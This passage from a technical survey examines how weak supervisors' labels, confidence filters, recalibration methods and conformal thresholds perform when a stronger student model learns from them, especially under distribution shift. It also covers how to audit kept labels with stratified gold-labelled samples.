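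Training on an easier mix of examples helped the two smaller students and slightly harmed the two larger ones. The easier mix explains most of the predictor's advantage for the 1.7-billion-parameter student and none of it for the largest. This fits the idea that stronger students lose more when a filter removes hard examples.

The last two rows both use correct labels and differ only in the choice of puzzles. The predictor's choice raised accuracy for two students and lowered it for the other two, by up to 1 point, so losing hard puzzles did little damage to average accuracy in this experiment. The students could still have become worse at the hardest puzzles, which an average over the whole test set would not show.

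Students did slightly better with the original labels than when the last 4.7 percent, which had been counted as errors, were replaced with gold ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues checked these supposed errors with the chess program Stockfish and found that many were good moves, often stronger than the official answer. Label purity can therefore understate the quality of a kept set when a question has several good answers.

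The results for the larger OLMo2 students show why a filter should not be judged by purity alone. Of the supervisor's labels that the predictor kept, 93 percent were correct, but the 13-billion-parameter student reached only 41.5 percent, compared with 54.5 percent with gold labels on random puzzles. A 7 percent error rate seems too low to explain a gap of 13 points. A more likely cause is that the kept set contained few puzzles the supervisor could not solve, and the supervisor solved only 28.5 percent of the test puzzles. The smallest OLMo2 student, which is the same size as the supervisor, showed almost no gap.

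### Weak supervision on unfamiliar inputs

In most of these experiments, the examples the supervisor labeled resembled its training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) instead trained the supervisor on one distribution and had it label data from another. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier, and the student was a classifier built on a much stronger pretrained network.

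On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the supervisor's accuracy was 54.9 percent and the student's was 66.8 percent, with a ceiling of 74.5 percent. On corrupted photographs, the student did worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. The pattern was similar for three more realistic changes: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from new periods. On average across these three, the supervisor scored 45.6 percent, the student 46.8 percent and a student trained on gold labels about 84 percent.

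Filtering by agreement hardly helped. Jeon and colleagues trained three supervisors from different random starting points. A student trained on their averaged labels for all images scored 49.8 percent, and one trained only on images where all three agreed scored 50.1 percent. Networks that differ only in their starting point probably share many of their mistakes, so unanimous answers can still be wrong. A method that learned during training how much to rely on each supervisor scored higher, at 52.0 percent, but still far below the ceiling.

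Small language models did better under a milder distribution shift. When Llama 3.2 1B labelled the sentiment of Amazon reviews for Llama 3.1 8B, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.31 for familiar reviewers and 0.11 for new ones. With Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, PGR fell from 0.53 to 0.30. These values are unreliable because the supervisors and ceilings were only about 2 to 4 points apart, but PGR was lower for new reviewers even though those tests had more training data, which should have helped.

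### Errors and miscalibration that the student inherits

Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a chain of Qwen3 models in chess, starting with 0.6 billion parameters, in which each model supervised the next larger one, up to the 14-billion-parameter model. They filtered the labels at every step with the correctness predictor. The final student reached 48.2 percent accuracy, compared with 44.1 percent when it learned directly from the smallest model. With randomly selected labels, accuracy rose only from 38.1 percent with direct training to 39.1 percent with the chain.

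If the next step filters by confidence instead, it matters whether a student copies its supervisor's miscalibration along with its answers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a bound on the difference. For two classes, it amounts to

$$|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{weak}}| \leq \sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$$

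where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the supervisor's. If $D$ is 0.01, the two ECEs can differ by at most 0.10, so a supervisor with an ECE of 0.25 would produce a student with an ECE of at least 0.15. At a $D$ of 0.1 the permitted difference is already 0.31, which is too wide to be of much use.

The inequality does not hold in general, but it does hold when researchers measure both models' calibration over the same fixed groups of inputs. Suppose half of the inputs belong to class A, and the supervisor gives class A a probability of 0.50 for every input. The supervisor is perfectly calibrated. A student that gives class A a probability of 0.51 for inputs in that class and 0.49 for the rest has a $D$ of only 0.0002, so the inequality would limit its ECE to 0.014. But this student is always right with a confidence of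 0.51, so its ECE is 0.49. The bound also applies only to calibration, so a student can still perfectly rank two classes that its supervisor cannot tell apart, as this one does.

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters on choosing the less harmful of two responses. Larger students tended to have higher ECE, meaning worse calibration. As the supervisor grew, the student's ECE first fell and then rose.

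Purity counts every wrong label equally, but some errors do more harm than others. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that a linear student trained with squared error inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Suppose a student predicts house prices from floor area alone. If the supervisor overvalues large houses, the student learns the same mistake. If the supervisor is instead misled by the colour of the front door, its errors cancel out as long as they average to zero at every floor area. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also proved that one cannot in general tell from unlabelled data which supervisor will teach the student best. Their results concern the choice among supervisors and rest on theory and synthetic data, so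 they are not a direct test of label filters. They suggest, however, that a filter could raise purity and still leave in the most harmful errors, such as a consistent misreading of sarcasm that a strong language model would easily learn.

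## Tests of recalibration, other signals and small gold-labelled samples

Researchers usually fit corrections for unreliable confidence scores on gold-labelled data from a familiar source. These corrections matter most when a filter handles inputs from other sources, so they need to work on inputs unlike those used to fit them.

### Recalibration under realistic shifts

The broadest comparison of recalibration methods comes from image classification. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on changes that occur in practice, such as new hospital scanners, new camera locations and new subtypes of familiar animals.

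Recalibration held up best under these changes when the researchers added unrelated images to the gold-labelled calibration set. They added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary calibration images, and the same textures helped with both chest X-rays and wildlife photographs. Temperature scaling with the textures worked at least as well as a more complex method that sets a separate temperature for each input. The methods that used the textures did not differ significantly in performance.

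A texture belongs to none of the classes, so every confident answer to it is wrong. Adding textures therefore probably raises the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on all inputs. The model in the earlier example had an accuracy of 0.90 on clean images and 0.60 on blurred ones, and a temperature fitted on clean images left its confidence on blurred ones at 0.78. A temperature of 2 lowers that confidence to 0.70, but it also lowers confidence on clean images to 0.81, well below the model's accuracy on them. Roschewitz and colleagues found this kind of trade-off on five of the eight tasks, where better calibration on changed images tended to come with worse calibration on familiar ones.

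They also tested a method that adjusts the temperature according to an input's distance from known examples, much like Yuksekgonul and colleagues' atypicality-aware recalibration. It helped considerably on mammograms, but with some methods it worsened calibration on tissue images. It had little effect on the two tasks with new subtypes, which fits Su and colleagues' finding that such distances often fail to identify new subtypes.

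Changes to training helped mainly when no recalibration followed. Label smoothing trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty, and entropy regularisation penalises very confident predictions. Combining the two gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, but after recalibration no training method consistently beat ordinary training. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift with every recalibration method. A separate comparison of model sizes suggested that this came from pretraining rather than size.

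Averaging the probabilities of three networks improved calibration on both familiar and changed images. Recalibrating each network before averaging worked better on changed images, while recalibrating the average worked better on familiar ones. Adding textures often made these ensembles' calibration worse, probably because averaging already lowers confidence where the networks disagree, so a higher temperature lowers it too far.

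These experiments measured ECE and the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities), but not ranking. A single temperature fitted with textures would barely change the order in which a filter drops labels. It could still improve the estimate of how many kept labels are correct, although Su and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on familiar subtypes can leave most of the calibration error on new subtypes.

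### Thresholds moved from easier to harder questions

A filter does not need calibrated probabilities if the researcher can choose its threshold directly on gold-labelled questions. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) tested how such a threshold performs on harder questions. Three small reasoning models solved each problem 16 times, and a separate reward model rated each solution. Confidence was the winning answer's share of the votes, with higher-rated solutions counting for more.

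The researchers used 200 problems to choose the lowest threshold that held the error rate within a target. They defined the error rate as the number of wrong answers kept divided by the number of all questions, including those the filter drops. If the filter keeps half the answers, an error rate of 5 percent means that 10 percent of the kept answers are wrong.

The table shows the results of choosing the threshold on GSM8K, with a target of 5 percent, and applying it to the competition problems in MATH.

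| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH | Errors, share of all MATH questions | Answers kept | Errors among kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73% | 72% | 4.3% | 61% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 87% | 62% | 15.0% | 66% | 23% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 91% | 59% | 34.1% | 90% | 38% |

Gemma's error rate was nearly seven times the target. Qwen3's error rate stayed within the target, but the model was about equally accurate on the two datasets, so MATH was hardly more difficult for it.

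Gu and colleagues split the increase in errors into two factors. Gemma was wrong 4.6 times as often on MATH as on GSM8K, and each wrong answer was 1.7 times as likely to pass the threshold. The greater number of wrong answers would have broken the limit even if confidence had separated wrong answers from right ones as well as before.

Moving a threshold in the other direction, from MATH to GSM8K, was safe but wasteful for Gemma and the DeepSeek model. Gemma's threshold rejected every answer on GSM8K, although 91 percent were right. Qwen3 exceeded both error targets, with error rates of 5.9 percent for the 5 percent target and 14.0 percent for the 10 percent target.

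#### Recalibration with 25 labels from the harder dataset

Choosing a new threshold on 25 gold-labelled MATH problems brought all three models back within the 10 percent target, but the filter then kept fewer answers.

| Model | Errors with GSM8K threshold | Answers kept | Errors with 25 MATH labels | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 7.3% | 70% | 5.4% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 26.1% | 86% | 8.4% | 41% |
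| Gemma 4 E4B | 40.9% | 99% | 6.1% | 19% |

This result is less useful for training a student than it looks. Gemma's 6.1 percent is a share of all questions, and the filter kept only 19 percent of the answers, so about a third of the kept answers were still wrong. The filter discarded four fifths of the data but raised the share of correct labels only from 59 to about 68 percent.

The small sample also made the procedure stricter. To allow for chance, the rule accepts at most one wrong answer among 25 calibration problems (4 percent) and at most four among 50 (8 percent). With 50 labels, the DeepSeek model kept more answers and its error rate was 11.6 percent, slightly above the target. The guarantee covers the average over many possible calibration samples, so the error rate for an individual threshold can exceed the target.

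#### When unanimous answers are wrong

With a target of 5 percent and calibration problems from MATH itself, the procedure rejected all of Gemma's answers, however many calibration problems it used. When all 16 solutions to a problem give the same answer, that answer's share of the vote is exactly 1, whatever the reward model's ratings. Any threshold below 1 therefore keeps every unanimous answer, including the wrong ones. With 200 calibration problems, the rule allows nine wrong answers, so if ten or more problems have a unanimous wrong answer, the threshold must be 1, which rejects every answer.

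More calibration data does not help, because the number of unanimous errors grows along with the number allowed. In the trials with a 10 percent target where the filter kept anything, it kept about a third of the answers, and about a third of those were wrong. This suggests that roughly a tenth of all problems had a wrong answer with almost complete agreement, about twice what a 5 percent target permits.

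Some of these answers may have been correct. In tests of another model, Gu and colleagues found that their grading on MATH rejected equivalent forms, such as −1/4 in place of −0.25. Where the errors are real, a different confidence score is needed, because no threshold can separate answers that all have the highest possible score.

#### Difficulty defined by the score under test

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on ARC-Challenge in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score and wanted 95 percent certainty that at most 10 percent of the kept answers were wrong. They chose the threshold on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard questions, then applied it to a mix in which half were hard.

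For Qwen3 4B, errors exceeded the limit in 47 percent of trials when the researchers added hard questions, compared with 11 percent when the mix of questions did not change. But they had defined hard questions as those on which the model's own confidence was low. They warn that adding hard questions therefore added low-confidence answers, which could undermine a confidence threshold simply because of how they defined difficulty. They repeated the test using another model's confidence to define difficulty.

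| Model | Trials over the limit, difficulty from its own confidence | Trials over the limit, difficulty from another model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 39% |

The original definition of difficulty, based on the model's own confidence, exaggerated the problem for Qwen3 and understated it for Gemma. It hid the problem completely in a more extreme test, where the researchers chose a threshold on easy questions only and applied it to hard ones only. The model was less confident on every hard question than on any easy one, so the filter kept no hard questions and made no errors. With difficulty based on another model, the filter kept some hard questions, and 23.3 percent of Qwen3's kept answers were wrong. This agrees with the results of Gu and colleagues, who avoided this circularity by using two separate datasets.

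Salem and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each difficulty group, with a common threshold as a fallback. With the original mix of questions, this eliminated violations for Qwen3 but reduced the share of answers kept from 85 to 48 percent. A single threshold strict enough to keep only 48 percent protected the worst group about equally well, so the method's advantage came mostly from keeping fewer answers. This would be expected if the groups were bands of the same confidence score, because separate thresholds would then add little to a single one.

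Unlike Gu and colleagues, they found that 25 gold labels from a new dataset were too few. The two findings are compatible because the guarantees differ. Getting 25 correct answers in a row is not enough to establish with 95 percent certainty that the error rate is at most 10 percent, because a model with an error rate of 11 percent would do so more than 5 percent of the time. At least 29 correct answers are needed. With gold labels from ARC-Challenge alone, the filter could keep 28 percent of Llama's answers after 50 labels, 56 percent after 100 and 70 percent after 500.

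The inputs can also change when the questions stay the same. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt so that Qwen3 reasoned before answering, 20.3 percent of the answers kept under the old threshold were wrong. A threshold chosen with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7 percent, but the share of answers kept fell from 67 to 36 percent.

### Other signals of correctness

A better threshold cannot improve a poor ranking, so some researchers have looked for signals that rank answers better.

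#### The student's estimate of what it can answer

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the strong student to decide when to ignore the weak supervisor. Using gold labels from ARC, they trained a 14-billion-parameter student to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. On other datasets, the student trained on its own answer whenever the estimate was above 0.8. Otherwise it used the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

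With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, this raised the student's accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points on each of three datasets. Part of the gain came from the extra gold labels. A student trained on the same ARC labels that did not use its estimates to choose between labels gained 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

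The researchers also measured how well the estimate separated questions the model could answer from those it could not. The table gives the AUROC after training on the same dataset and after training only on ARC.

| Test questions | Trained on the same dataset | Trained only on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.921 | 0.893 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 0.851 | 0.790 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.880 | 0.799 |
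| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.734 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 0.693 | 0.477 |

The estimate transferred well to other science questions and moderately well to reading and everyday reasoning, but on GSM8K it was no better than chance. Lang and colleagues describe the overall transfer as decent, but it was weakest on the two datasets that were hardest for the model. They reported student accuracy only for the three datasets where it was strongest. GSM8K also has a different format from ARC, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the poor transfer.

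#### Probes of a small model's answers

Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, looked for a signal inside the small model after it had answered. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 4B so that its internal state at the last token of an answer would indicate whether the answer was right. They fitted a probe, a logistic regression that turns this state into a probability that the answer is right. The method resembles the correctness predictor of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, except that the fine-tuning also changes the model.

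The probe ranked answers well. For answers given without step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning raised its AUROC from 0.716 to 0.840 on clinical exam questions (MedQA), from 0.680 to 0.759 on medical entrance-exam questions (MedMCQA) and from 0.752 to 0.914 on general reasoning tasks (BBH). Even a 2-billion-parameter version reached 0.777, 0.720 and 0.822, respectively.

The researchers used the probe to decide which answers to send to a person. Sending 8.7 percent of the clinical questions reduced the share answered wrongly from 14.3 to 9.7 percent. Sending 10 percent of the reasoning questions left wrong answers on 4.9 percent of all questions, compared with 7.6 percent when the researchers ranked the answers by sequence likelihood instead.

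However, Alkiek and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on the same dataset, with about 10,000 gold-labelled training questions for each medical test and 2,200 for the reasoning tasks. Their good results are therefore weak evidence that the probes would work on unfamiliar inputs. They cite earlier work in which such probes transferred poorly between datasets. The predictor that Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved from chess to multiple-choice questions also transferred poorly.

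In the reasoning results, a classifier that saw only the text of the questions predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.714. The dataset has 16 kinds of task, so part of the probe's success may come from recognising the kinds the model does badly on. That would not transfer to a kind of task missing from the training questions.

#### Training a model to state better confidence

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, tested whether better stated confidence transfers. They trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 math problems. The models stated their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The reward for a stated confidence $p$ was

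$$R = 1 - (p - t)^2$$

For the confidence stated before reasoning, $t$ was the share of the model's sampled answers to that problem that were right. For the confidence stated after answering, $t$ was 1 if that answer was right and 0 otherwise. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $p = q$, so exaggerating lowers the expected reward.

The table shows the final stated confidence of the smaller model before and after this training.

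| Test questions | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems like those in training | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |

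Calibration improved on all three unfamiliar datasets, a better result than most recalibration methods achieve. The ranking of answers by confidence improved less, and not at all on GPQA. Training that removed more than three quarters of the calibration error would therefore have helped almost nothing in a filter that kept a fixed share of the GPQA answers. On SimpleQA the model was still very overconfident, and its average stated confidence was about 35 percent if it was overconfident throughout.

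The 30-billion-parameter model did better. Its AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731 on GPQA and from 0.597 to 0.857 on TriviaQA, so training on mathematics can improve the ranking on other subjects in some models. GPQA has only 198 questions, which makes its figures imprecise.

When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE was higher on all three unfamiliar datasets for both models. Another training method in the comparison, which elicited confidence only before reasoning, gave the larger model an ECE of 0.023 on familiar math problems but an AUROC of 0.508. The model's stated confidence was close to its average accuracy but barely better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from errors.

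### Auditing the kept labels

Gold labels from the pool itself avoid the transfer problem. Even a small sample can show whether a filter has worked, as long as the sample covers the inputs where errors are likely.

Suppose a filter has kept 10,000 weak labels. A person checks 149 of them, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $r$, the chance of such a result would be

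$$(1-r)^{149}$$

The probability of finding no errors among the 149 checked answers falls to 5 percent when the error rate $r$ is 0.02, so the error rate is at most 2 percent with 95 percent confidence. Shen's calculation for a single threshold is the same when none of the checked answers is wrong. One error among the 149 would raise the limit to 3.1 percent.

Suppose that a tenth of the kept labels belong to atypical inputs, so that about 15 of the 149 checked labels are atypical. Even with all 15 correct, the audit is consistent with up to 18 percent of atypical labels being wrong, because $(1-0.18)^{15}$ is about 0.05.

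Such a misleading result would not be unusual. If a tenth of the atypical labels and none of the typical ones were wrong, the overall error rate would be 1 percent, and 22 percent of random audits of this size would find no errors.

#### Stratifying by input type

The remedy is to stratify the sample by drawing a chosen number of labels from each group. The limits below assume that the person finds no errors, and each holds with 95 percent confidence for its own group.

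| Audit | Typical labels checked | Atypical labels checked | Limit for typical | Limit for atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 at random | 134 | 15 | 2.2% | 18% |
| 149, split evenly | 75 | 74 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 149 from each group | 149 | 149 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Splitting the same number of labels evenly between the two groups gives a much tighter limit for atypical inputs and a somewhat looser one for typical inputs. Reaching a 2 percent limit for both groups takes 298 labels, 149 per group. Random sampling would take about 1,490 labels to include 149 atypical inputs. If both limits must hold together with 95 percent confidence, each group needs 183 labels.

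#### Why confidence alone is not enough

Stratifying by confidence instead, by checking equal numbers of labels from high and low confidence bands, can miss the problem when both bands contain the same share of atypical inputs. Suppose the 10,000 kept labels have the following errors.

| Confidence band | Input type | Labels | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Typical | 4,500 | 45 | 1% |
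| Higher | Atypical | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Lower | Typical | 4,500 | 90 | 2% |
| Lower | Atypical | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The error rate is 2.9 percent in the higher confidence band and 2.8 percent in the lower one. Auditing by confidence alone would suggest that errors are rare and evenly spread. Auditing by input type alone would show error rates of 1.5 percent for typical inputs and 15 percent for atypical ones, but the researcher might then try to fix the atypical group with a stricter threshold. Keeping only the higher band would raise that group's error rate to 20 percent. Jones and colleagues found this kind of effect in groups with many confident errors.

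Only a sample stratified by both can detect this. About 100 labels from each of the two atypical groups would give a standard error of 5 percentage points for the difference between their error rates, just enough to distinguish 20 percent from 10. To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the researcher has to weight each group's rate by its share of the kept labels. In the example this gives 2.85 percent, while a simple average of the four rates gives 8.25 percent.

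#### Choosing the groups and the gold labels

The groups should not come from the confidence score under test, for the reason that Salem and colleagues identified. An input's source, topic, date or language is often known without any model, and another model's confidence can serve as a rough measure of difficulty. It is also worth drawing part of the sample at random from all the kept labels, because it may include groups that nobody thought of. Small groups can still be missed. If a group makes up 1 percent of the kept labels, a random sample of 149 has a 22 percent chance of containing none of it.

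The gold labels' error rate must also be lower than the error limit the researcher wants to establish. If 2 percent of the gold labels are wrong, an audit of 149 correct weak labels will find about three apparent errors, which raises the limit to about 5 percent. Mistakes in gold labels also matter when the labels are used to set a filter's threshold. When Salem and colleagues deliberately corrupted 5 percent of their calibration labels, the share of Qwen3's answers that the filter could keep fell from 85 to 57 percent. With 10 percent corrupted, it fell to 9 percent.

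The labels used to set the threshold cannot also be used for the audit, because the researcher chose the threshold for its good results on those labels. A fresh sample avoids this, but if the researcher audits several filters and reports only the best, the limit needs a correction like Shen's for the number of attempts.

Checking some of the dropped labels would also help estimate how many correct labels the filter discards. If 60 of 100 dropped atypical labels are correct, the filter is discarding more good examples than errors in that group, and the researcher may do better to have people label those inputs than to leave them out of the student's training.
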